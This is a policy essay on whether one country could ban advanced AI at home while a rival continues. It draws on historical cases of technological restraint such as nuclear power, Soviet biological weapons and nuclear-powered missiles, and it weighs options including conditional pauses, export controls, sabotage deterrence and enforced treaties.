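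Security was hardly an obstacle to Germany's ban on nuclear power. Germany had no nuclear weapons and relied on its allies for deterrence, so its power stations had no military role. Energy became a security problem in 2022, when Russia cut off most of Germany's gas. The government kept the last three reactors open for an extra three and a half months, then closed them in April 2023. The ban survived, but Germany could buy gas elsewhere. A country that had banned AI might find no other supplier of what it had given up.

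France kept its reactors, along with the engineers who know how to build them, and sold some of the electricity to Germany. Because France is an ally, this did not make Germany less safe. Giving up nuclear power hurt mostly Germans, including through air pollution from the extra coal their power stations burned. They also still live near French and Swiss reactors that they cannot close.

Austria's ban on nuclear power did little to protect it from reactors in other countries. In a 1978 referendum, a narrow majority voted against opening the country's only nuclear power station, which was ready to run, and parliament then banned nuclear power. In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. Rain brought down so much of the fallout over Austria that it became one of the most contaminated countries outside the Soviet Union. In Britain, more than 2,000 kilometres from the reactor,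 restrictions on some sheep farms lasted until 2012. Soviet officials admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later.

Most of the serious harm from the Chernobyl accident was in the Soviet Union. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months, the authorities evacuated more than 100,000 people, and thousands of people who were children in Belarus, Ukraine and Russia at the time later developed thyroid cancer. Nobody abroad died of radiation sickness. Only a small share of the harm fell on other countries because fallout thins out as it travels, whereas a computer program that copies itself does not get weaker with distance.

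Even a disaster this large did not end the Soviet nuclear industry. The last reactor at Chernobyl itself kept running until December 2000.

### Biological weapons after 1969

On 25 November 1969, Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. It destroyed its entire stockpile over the next three years and kept only defensive research, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*.

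Nixon gave up biological weapons that worked because he thought the country didn't need them. Issues in Science and Technology points out that the American programme had just reached fruition after 25 years of work. The government said that the weapons were unpredictable and of little military use, and it already had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. It also had good reason to discourage a weapon that much poorer countries could afford.

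The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme rather than giving it up. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that the programme was so unproductive in the late 1960s that military commanders considered closing it. Sometime between 1969 and 1971, the leadership decided instead to expand it with the new techniques of genetic engineering. The Soviet Union was already violating the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty banning such weapons, when it signed in April 1972. According to *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the programme grew to include five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and factories, and the West learned its full size only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

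The American halt probably didn't cause this expansion. Zilinskas attributes much of it to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who wanted to modernise Soviet biology and reportedly said that the Party would pay for a weapon but not for ten medicines. Ovchinnikov's main military ally, General Yefim Smirnov, was defending the existing programme against colleagues who thought nuclear weapons had made it redundant. Zilinskas suggests that Nixon's decision might have helped those colleagues, since it implied that the Americans agreed with them.

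However, many Soviet officials did not believe the Americans had stopped. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured a former American weapons laboratory that was becoming a cancer research centre, and complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB, the Soviet security service, told weapons scientists that the United States was still developing biological weapons, so they had to do the same.

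The United States had helped to create this belief. In the late 1960s it ran a disinformation campaign that falsely implied it had a secret biological weapons programme, according to *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' summary of a 2012 history by Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg. A country that banned AI development would find it even harder to prove that it had stopped. Its data centres would still be running existing products, and from outside they would look much the same as data centres training a new model.

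The Soviet Union's biological weapons were frightening but gave it little advantage. Its scientists worked on making plague resistant to antibiotics and smallpox deadlier, and Zilinskas thinks NATO countries would have been poorly prepared for an attack on their crops and livestock. In a major war, these weapons might have killed huge numbers of people who survived the nuclear strikes. But no such war happened, and the Soviet Union never completed the system for delivering the germs by intercontinental missile. Soviet leaders also couldn't openly use the programme to threaten anyone, because it was secret.

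American openness also helped the Soviet programme somewhat. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the US government declassified many documents from its own old programme in the 1970s, and that one Soviet bomblet closely resembled an American design described in them. The government reclassified many of the papers only in 2001. A follower can therefore keep learning from a leader that has stopped, if the leader publishes what it knows.

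Nixon's decision made the 1972 treaty easier to negotiate, and most countries have since joined it. But the treaty has no inspection system, so it did little to stop governments willing to cheat.

### Who suffered from the Soviet leaks?

On 2 April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million, and killed at least 66 people. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) established the date from weather records and the movements of army reservists who had attended classes nearby that week. Of the 66 patients whose homes and workplaces the researchers could identify, 57 had probably spent their days in a narrow zone stretching about four kilometres downwind of the laboratory. Sheep and cattle died in villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

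All the known victims were Soviet. The city was well over a thousand kilometres from the nearest foreign country, and anthrax doesn't normally pass from person to person. The wind was also blowing away from most of the city. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy head of the programme's civilian branch, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter, and that a wind in the opposite direction could have killed hundreds of thousands. His figure is probably too high. Meselson and colleagues estimate that 1–2% of the workers at a ceramics factory in the path of the spores fell ill. At that rate, the whole city would have had 12,000 to 24,000 cases.

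An earlier leak of smallpox was more dangerous for other countries, because smallpox is contagious. During an open-air weapons test on an island in the Aral Sea, the wind carried the virus to a research ship, where it infected a scientist. Zilinskas dates the accident to 1972 and reports that the scientist infected 11 other people, five of whom died. Other accounts give 1971 and three deaths. Quarantine and vaccination stopped the outbreak, but a modified virus that resisted the vaccine might have spread much further.

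Neither accident ended the programme. After the Sverdlovsk leak, the military moved production to Stepnogorsk, in what is now Kazakhstan. Soviet officials blamed the outbreak on contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. American analysts began to look closely at the outbreak only in 1980, after reports appeared in the Western press. They checked satellite images from the previous spring and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. President Boris Yeltsin said in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

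The Sverdlovsk leak was small enough to stay inside the Soviet Union and for the authorities to hide, and the Soviet biological weapons programme carried on for more than a decade afterwards. This case is discouraging for a government that hopes a rival's recklessness will put the rival out of the race.

### A nuclear-powered missile

From 1957 to 1964 the United States tried to build a cruise missile powered by a nuclear reactor, under the name Project Pluto. The missile would have flown deep into enemy territory at treetop height, faster than sound, and dropped several nuclear bombs on the way. In May 1964 the engine passed a ground test, running at 513 megawatts and producing about 35,000 pounds of thrust, according to *The flying crowbar*. The government cancelled the project that July.

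By the time the United States cancelled Pluto, American intercontinental ballistic missiles had become reliable, reached their targets much faster than Pluto would have, and could get past any defence of the time, as Chapman University's *Project Pluto* explains. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pluto*, written before the cancellation, reported that the Pentagon had shown no real interest in new strategic weapons for three years because it considered its existing missiles invulnerable.

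Pluto also had serious drawbacks. The engine would have released radioactive material, and the missile might have had to fly over American allies to reach its targets. *SLAM*, an account of the missile's development, says that the Defense and State Departments ended the programme as "too provocative". Many people feared that if the United States deployed it, the Soviet Union would have to build one too.

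The Soviet Union also shelved its project to build nuclear-powered missiles because it was too hazardous, according to Castanet's *Russia has tested a new nuclear-capable missile, Putin and top general say*. Neither side needed a treaty to stop, since both had ballistic missiles and neither much wanted nuclear-powered ones.

Decades later Russia changed its mind. According to TASS's *Russia gradually develops nuclear forces*, it began developing the Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, after the United States announced in December 2001 that it was leaving the treaty that limited missile defences. Better defences might one day stop ballistic missiles, so a weapon that could approach from any direction was worth reconsidering. A government's reasons for giving up a technology can therefore disappear long afterwards, and AI capabilities change much faster than missile defences.

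The Burevestnik missile has mostly endangered Russians. By 2019 Russia had tested it at least 13 times, with only two partial successes, according to Censor.NET's *Russia is likely preparing new test of ’Burevestnik’ cruise missile*. In August that year an explosion at a naval test range near the village of Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed five nuclear engineers and two servicemen. Radioactivity rose briefly in a nearby city. Russia never named the weapon, but the United States said it was the Burevestnik.

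As at Sverdlovsk, a fatal accident did not stop Russia's work on the Burevestnik cruise missile. In October 2025 Russia's top general reported that the missile had flown 14,000 kilometres in 15 hours, and in May 2026 President Putin said development was in its final stage. The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026) reported in August that both of Russia's aircraft for tracking such tests had arrived at an Arctic airfield. If the missile leaves a radioactive trail, as some observers expect, neighbours such as Norway might eventually share the harm.

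Russia has gained little in return. The Burevestnik's reported flight averaged about 930 kilometres an hour, roughly the speed of an airliner, whereas a ballistic missile covers a similar distance in well under an hour. American defences could not stop a full Russian missile attack even without the Burevestnik, so it is mainly insurance against better defences in future.

### How common is restraint?

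Countries have given up many other promising technologies. They started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union dropped plans for weapons that would scatter radioactive dust, even though an attempt to ban such weapons by treaty had failed. In the early 1990s DARPA, the US military's research agency, ended a ten-year AI effort to build thinking machines and spent the money on more practical computing.

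It is hard to tell how often countries have shown real restraint. Weapons that nobody built leave few records, so historians probably miss many cases. People also tend to assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked, even if officials at the time thought it might work. Both problems make restraint look rarer than it was.

Other problems make giving up a technology alone look more common than it is. Many projects on lists of abandoned technologies ended because they cost too much or didn't work, so they are weak evidence of whether a country would give up something valuable. Other cases are false because the country secretly continued its work. Until the defections began in 1989, an outsider could easily have counted the Soviet Union among the countries that had given up biological weapons.

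Countries also tend to give up weapons when they feel safe. South Africa dismantled its six nuclear bombs around 1990, as the Cold War and the fighting in neighbouring Angola and Namibia were ending. It had no nuclear-armed rival trying to overtake it. Several other countries dropped their nuclear programmes because they could rely on American protection. The United States would have no stronger ally to rely on if it gave up AI.

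Japan is a better example of how a large military disadvantage can build up. Its Tokugawa rulers restricted firearms for about 250 years, which was safe as long as they controlled the country and foreign powers left it alone. When American warships arrived in 1853, Japan was too weak to resist American demands, and it soon signed treaties that opened its ports on unfavourable terms. Guns were only part of the problem, because Japan had also fallen behind in steamships and industry. But AI might also affect a whole economy, and a country that stopped developing it would probably have less than 250 years before another country took advantage.

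### Where AI is different

The table compares AI with the four technologies discussed in most detail.

| Technology | Who paid for development | How easily a rival could copy it | What the country that stopped could use instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supersonic airliner | Mostly the government | With great difficulty | Slower airliners |
| Nuclear power | Governments and electricity companies | Over many years | Coal, gas, renewables, imported electricity |
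| Biological weapons | The government | With difficulty, though published designs helped | Nuclear weapons |
| Nuclear-powered missile | The government | With great difficulty | Ballistic missiles |
| Advanced AI | Mostly private companies | Very easily, with access to the model's files | Existing AI and, for defence, nuclear weapons |

Who pays may be the biggest practical difference between these technologies and AI. Congress ended the supersonic airliner by refusing to pay for it, and Nixon couldn't continue without that money. Nixon could end the biological weapons programme without persuading any shareholders, because the government was its only customer. Private companies pay for AI, so development continues unless Congress passes a law against it, and a president who disagrees can veto that law.

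Nuclear power is the closest commercial comparison. Germany had to compensate the owners of its nuclear plants, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay four energy companies about €2.4 billion. American technology companies were expected to invest more than 300 times that amount in AI in 2026 alone, so they would have far more to lose from a ban and far more money to fight it. Unlike Pluto, which would have been worthless until it could fly, AI also earns money at every stage of its development.

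AI is also much easier to copy. Soviet spies obtained documents about Concorde, but the Soviet Tu-144 was still too unreliable to stay in service. A stolen AI model works exactly as well as the original. A country that banned AI development would have to keep guarding its best models, or its rival could steal them and start where the country had stopped. Declassifying AI research, as the United States did with its biological weapons research, would be a more serious mistake.

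These cases are least informative about a technology that might decide the balance of power. When the United States gave up Pluto and biological weapons, it had more than 25,000 nuclear warheads and believed that the abandoned weapons would add little to that arsenal. If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would still protect a country that lost the AI race, giving up AI might be somewhat similar. But if AI could make nuclear weapons useless, none of these cases is a good precedent, because no country in them gave up a weapon that it expected to be decisive while a rival was racing to build it.

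The United States also underestimated the Soviet biological weapons programme for about 20 years, and it was still secure when it discovered the programme's full size. With a lead in AI of perhaps seven months, it would have to notice a similar mistake much sooner.

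## Would a country that bans AI at home let its rival race?

Thane Ruthenis, whose comments on LessWrong set out the conditions for a domestic-only ban, doubted that a country that banned AI would tolerate a rival's AI project. Germany, by contrast, did not threaten to attack French nuclear power stations when it closed its own. Ruthenis argued that a government would ban AI only if it expected disastrous accidents, and that a technology capable of such disasters would also give enormous power to anyone who learned to control it. The government would therefore want to stop its rival too, by force if necessary. By this reasoning, a government that wasn't worried enough to risk a nuclear war over the rival's project probably wouldn't ban AI at home either.

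By this argument, a domestic-only ban would rarely make sense once AI affected the balance of power. Ruthenis allowed an exception for a government that expected the rival's disaster to stay within the rival's borders. Any other government that banned AI at home would also try to stop its rival. Ruthenis thought the government would rarely have to fight, because the rival would see that it was serious and give in.

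The other commenter didn't believe the threat would work. A leader who launches nuclear weapons will probably die within hours, but would probably live by backing down, perhaps under occupation. Each side would expect the other to back down, so the rival would keep building. Ruthenis replied that by this logic no country would use nuclear weapons to resist an invasion either. The countries that wanted a ban could then invade the one that refused, or destroy only its data centres, without fearing a nuclear response.

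People were still arguing about this in 2026. Zvi's *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* reproduces an exchange in which Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said that a government should obviously be willing to risk war if a foreign laboratory is working towards superintelligence. Scott Alexander replied that this matters only in the small fraction of cases where the US government is very worried about AI and China's is not. A domestic-only ban based on fear of AI would also require this unusual difference between governments.

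### Why a government might stop only itself

A ban at home does a country much less harm than a war, so a government can fear AI enough to ban it at home but not enough to attack a rival's project. Suppose the government counts an AI catastrophe as a loss of 100, a war with its rival as a loss of 60, and a ban at home as a loss of 10. Suppose also that each country's project adds its own risk of catastrophe, and that attacking the rival's data centres would end its project but has a 50% chance of starting the war. On these invented numbers, the government should ban AI at home if its own project has more than a 10% chance of causing the catastrophe, and attack only if the rival's project has more than a 30% chance. If it puts both risks at 20%, it should stop its own companies but not attack the rival.

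Ruthenis's argument is stronger when the rival is weak. If an attack had only a 10% chance of starting the war, the government should attack once the rival's risk passed 6%. It would also have more reason to attack if it feared that the rival would keep control of its AI and use it to dominate others.

Many countries couldn't stop a rival from developing AI. If Australia banned AI, it would have no realistic way to force the United States or China to do the same. A superpower might fail too, because its rival could bury its data centres and surround them with air defences.

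Ruthenis made an exception for a government that expects its rival's disaster to stay abroad. Such a government has no reason to fight a war to prevent the disaster, though the evidence for that expectation is weak.

A government that bans AI to please its voters may have no strategy towards its rival. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* summarises, and mostly disputes, Leicht's argument that the pause most likely to pass would be unilateral and worse than no pause. Leicht expects that its supporters would be motivated mainly by concerns other than human extinction, so it would lack essential parts such as export controls. The bills of 2026 only partly fit this prediction. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill restricts exports, but according to the Washington Free Beacon, its sponsors also claim that it would stop a global race, which it couldn't do without China.

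Finally, a country might refuse to build superintelligence because it believes that doing so is wrong. Zvi rejects the excuse that someone else will do it anyway, and a legislature could take the same view. Many countries have abolished the death penalty without threatening those that keep it. This comparison is weaker if the rival's project could kill people in the home country, because the government would also have a duty to protect them.

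### Policies towards the rival

A government that has stopped AI development at home still has to decide what to do about its rival. It could combine several of the policies in the table.

| Policy | What the home country does | Is the ban still domestic-only? |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the rival alone | Nothing beyond ordinary diplomacy | Yes |
| Prepare for the rival's AI | Strengthens its networks and armed forces | Yes |
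| Conditional pause | Resumes development if the rival doesn't follow | Yes, while it lasts |
| Restrict chips and models | Refuses to supply what the rival needs | Yes, if the rival remains free to use other suppliers |
| Share safety research | Helps the rival keep control of its AI | Yes |
| Threaten sabotage | Prepares to disrupt or destroy the rival's project | No |
| Seek an enforced treaty | Negotiates inspections and penalties for all members | Only until the treaty takes effect |

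Leaving the rival alone takes the least effort at first. It makes sense for a government that expects the rival to gain little from advanced AI, or to become more careful without a competitor. But if the government is wrong, its country will have no protection.

### Preparing for a rival's AI

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, published by the think tank RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a way for the United States to prepare without trying to win or slow the race to advanced AI. They think an all-out race is dangerous for the United States because each side expects the first state with AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

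They recommend making American AI infrastructure more resilient and developing ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces, which could change quickly. The aim is to avoid a strategic disaster however AI develops, and to leave future leaders as many options as possible. They draw on the Cold War, when some military developments made the nuclear rivalry more stable. Missile submarines, for example, made a surprise attack less tempting because the victim could still retaliate.

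Frelinger and Mueller don't propose a ban, and they also want their strategy to avoid disrupting American technological progress. But a country that had stopped developing AI would need similar preparations even more. Without new AI, it could still build spare power lines, disconnect vital systems from the internet and hide its nuclear weapons better. Repairing flaws in its software before the rival used newer models to find them would be harder. How long these preparations kept it safe would depend on how fast the rival's AI improved.

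### Stopping on condition that others follow

In autumn 2026 Scott Alexander and Geoffrey Irving disagreed about whether an AI company should stop developing AI even if others don't. In *Against SURA*, Alexander rejected a duty to stop that would also apply to countries. Under the definition Zvi quotes, a country would have to ban or heavily restrict AI even if it expected China to continue. But the dispute with Irving is about companies, and only some of the arguments apply to countries.

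In Zvi's summary, Alexander thinks a global pause is unlikely, so much of humanity's chance of survival depends on his fallback, in which the safety-minded companies in the lead pause later. If they stopped now, they would lose the lead. Alexander gave a really good version of the fallback a better than 90% chance of working. Habryka found it "extremely wild" to expect anyone to solve the problem with a lead of six to 12 months.

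Alexander's argument also depends on those companies stopping when the time comes. In a later reply to a critic, which Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, he acknowledged some risk that they would fail to agree on a pause.

Irving, who defended conditional pauses against Alexander, added that a company pausing alone can define the pause to suit its own teams and projects. This is much easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors, and the company can adapt and tighten the definition as others join.

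A national legislature could also write its own definition. But a pause designed around one country's companies might be hard for another country to copy. If Congress banned training runs above a certain size, for example, China might call this unfair because its companies have fewer chips and rely more on efficient methods.

The option to resume also works well for states. Suppose the United States has a seven-month lead and passes a ban that ends after two months unless China has passed one too. If China keeps its full pace, the American lead falls to five months, and if China slows to half pace, it falls to six. The United States would risk far less than it would with a permanent ban. But two months is very little time for Beijing to change its policy, so the deadline would probably have to be longer, which would increase the risk.

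A state would find it harder than a company to judge whether others had followed. Even companies that promise to pause only if others do would, as Irving pointed out, have to act on ambiguous evidence about their competitors, which companies rarely do. Washington could see whether Chinese companies had stopped releasing models, but not whether they had stopped training them. A useful condition would therefore need to be one both sides could check, such as cutting the power to certain data centres while inspectors watched.

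The rival would also have to believe that the original ban was real. In a discussion of *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, from an earlier debate about pausing AI, one commenter argued that a halt by a single company or country isn't credible without assurances and gives an advantage to the least responsible developers. A government could provide those assurances by inviting foreign inspectors into its data centres, but the advantage would remain until the ban expired.

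A national ban with an expiry date could also be followed by a surge in AI development. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, warns that developers who are confident an agreement will not be renewed can spend its last months preparing to speed up. Under a national ban, American companies might likewise stockpile chips and data, then start their largest training runs on the day it ended. Congress could prevent some of this by raising the limit on computing power in steps.

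A state also has more to lose from pausing than a company does. If one American company pauses and never catches up, its American competitors may still keep the country ahead of China, but they can't if the whole country pauses. But a law would stop all the American companies together, so none would have to fear losing business to another.

The Ethereum co-founder Vitalik (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that Alexander's fallback is much like cruder calls for American dominance, because both have people who consider themselves the good side racing to get there first. He would rather people followed rules that would make the world better if everyone followed them. His objection also applies to states. If American officials race because they trust themselves more than China, Chinese officials can use the same argument to race against America. This is a good reason to want a rule that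 both countries could accept, but it doesn't show that either would be safe if it followed the rule alone.

### Signing first and stopping later

Leahy and Alfour, of ControlAI, want international agreements that take effect only once enough countries have joined, so that no country has to take what they call a "leap of faith" by stopping before the others. This reverses the order in which countries would make their promises under a conditional pause.

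Leahy and Alfour propose this as an alternative to banning new data centres in the United States alone. They argue that such a ban would weaken the country and give China no reason to stop. Chinese companies could still build superintelligence, and they note that Alibaba openly says it is trying to.

Leahy and Alfour's willingness to ban superintelligence unilaterally depends on distinguishing it from its "precursors", such as chips and today's AI systems. A country that keeps the precursors gives up much less by stopping alone, but the distinction is hard to put into law. A company could legally buy the chips, improve the algorithms and train ever stronger models, so regulators would have to recognise the last step before superintelligence in advance. The ban would fail if they drew the line too late, but drawing it early to be safe would also ban some of the precursors that Leahy and Alfour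 want to keep.

An agreement that takes effect only once enough countries join has another weakness, because every government can sign and then wait for the others while development continues everywhere. A conditional pause at least gives the rival something to respond to. A government could do both, signing the agreement and then pausing development for a few months to encourage others to join.

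### Restricting chips and access to models

A country that stops developing AI can still make its rival's work harder. It can refuse to sell advanced chips, prevent foreign companies from renting them, and cut off access to its best models. The rival remains free to develop AI with its own resources, so the ban still applies only at home. If the home country pressed every chip-making country to cut off supplies until the rival shut its laboratories, it would be trying to impose the ban abroad.

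The United States needs help with these restrictions because other countries make much of the equipment. On 15 November 2026 it joined nine other members of Pax Silica, an American-led group on technology supply chains, in signing a declaration on protecting the supply chains behind AI. The other signers included Japan, South Korea, India and the United Kingdom. The declaration, printed in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), calls for cooperation in enforcing members' rules on sensitive technology.

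An American ban could weaken this group. The declaration also promises growth based on AI, and its proposed working groups include one on adopting AI in important industries. If the United States stopped developing AI but still asked its partners to give up sales to China, they might lose some of these benefits as well as the sales. Some might start selling to China, or take over the work that American companies had stopped doing.

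Export controls also don't stop companies from giving knowledge away. Leahy and Alfour complain that American companies publish important techniques in research papers, and that some of their staff leave for Chinese companies. A ban could make both problems worse if it left thousands of researchers without work. The government could pay them to work on safety instead, and restrict what they publish about making models more capable.

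### Sharing safety research

If harm from a rival's AI would spread across borders, the home country has a reason to help the rival keep its AI under control. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that loses control of its AI endangers every other state. The home country could publish ways to detect deception in models, share its test results, or warn the rival about a training method that had gone wrong.

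Some of this help is much easier to give than the rest. Hendrycks and colleagues consider making current AI systems follow instructions a fairly well-defined technical problem, and distinguish it from the continual work of managing systems that rapidly redesign themselves. The home country can publish its research on the first problem, but the rival would have to manage its self-redesigning systems itself.

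Safety research could also help the rival win. A model that reliably follows orders is more useful to an army, so better control reduces the risk of an accident but increases the risk of domination by the rival. Whether sharing the research is worthwhile depends on how much of the harm from an accident would reach the home country. Methods for detecting an escaped AI are safer to share than methods for making an AI obey.

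A country with a ban would have less to teach its rival over time. Its researchers could keep studying the models it already had, but the rival's newer models might fail in ways the older ones never did. Sharing is therefore most useful early in a ban, unless the rival lets foreign researchers examine its models.

### Threatening sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think that states will deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage AI projects before they succeed. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, in which states deter a nuclear attack by threatening to retaliate after it.

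A state would begin by spying on its rival's laboratories. If it found a project that might give the rival a monopoly on power, or that might escape control, it could secretly interfere with the training runs. If that failed, it could launch larger cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already close to this situation, because data centres are relatively easy to sabotage. To keep the situation stable, they want states to make clear how they would respond to particular actions, build data centres far from cities, and let other countries see what happens inside them.

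They prefer this to a voluntary moratorium because nobody could yet verify that others had stopped, and each side would suspect the other of working in secret. They also reject a secret-weapon project that concentrates the United States' best researchers and chips in one desert compound, because China could see the compound by satellite and would not wait for it to succeed.

An attack would be hard to time, because the attacker has to wait until it is reasonably sure that the rival is trying to gain dominance but must act before the rival succeeds. If AI automates its own research, there may be very little time between those two points. The rival could also spread its computers over many sites or put them underground, in which case cyberattacks might not be enough and the attacker would need heavier weapons.

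An attack might also make the rival more determined. The other commenter in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that bombing has often had this effect, and expected a superpower under attack to put its whole economy into AI. Yudkowsky and Soares are more confident, and in *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?* they cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 as a precedent for using limited force against a dangerous technology. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so we can infer little from that strike about what would happen if the United States bombed data centres in China.

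MAIM doesn't require anyone to stop developing AI. A state that combined it with a ban at home would also be using threats to stop its rival, so the ban would no longer be domestic only. The state's one advantage would be that it had no superintelligence project for the rival to attack in retaliation, though the rival could still attack the state's power stations or satellites.

The ban would also slowly weaken the threat. Cyberattacks increasingly depend on AI, so a country with old models would find it harder to break into the rival's laboratories unnoticed. Its missiles would remain dangerous for longer than its cyberattacks, so the country might eventually have few options between bombing the rival and doing nothing.

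### Seeking an enforced treaty

A country could also treat its own ban as a step towards a treaty. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom agreeing that any attempt to build superintelligence threatens their survival. These countries would monitor one another and give other countries clear warnings, with military force as a last resort. Leahy and Alfour describe milder penalties that could come first, including export controls on countries that build too many data centres, then tariffs, sanctions or trade embargoes. Once such a treaty took effect, the country's ban would be part of an enforced international one.

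Opponents doubt that a treaty would hold. The Washington Free Beacon points out that five countries had nuclear weapons when the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty began, and that four more have acquired them since. It credits restraint mostly to American power, because allies under American protection didn't need their own weapons. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the nuclear record fairly good, since there has been no large nuclear war in more than eighty years. But an AI treaty might need a better record. The world has survived four additional nuclear powers, but it wouldn't survive even one violator building superintelligence if the technology is as dangerous as Yudkowsky and Soares believe.

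Members would also need to be able to leave the treaty if a country outside it started to catch up. Finke considers an agreement between China and NATO countries to limit the computing power used to train AI, and recommends letting a country withdraw with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a leading data centre has taken about four months, so members should have time to respond before an outsider could use one. A country that had stopped alone could repeal its law without notice, but it might need at least four months to reopen its laboratories and rehire their staff.

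If the United States stopped first, a treaty could become easier or harder to negotiate. Stopping would show that it was serious, and Beijing could no longer suspect that Washington wanted only China to stop. But China might be willing to accept inspectors only in return for an American halt, which would already have happened. If the ban were set to end without a deal, American negotiators could still offer to extend it.
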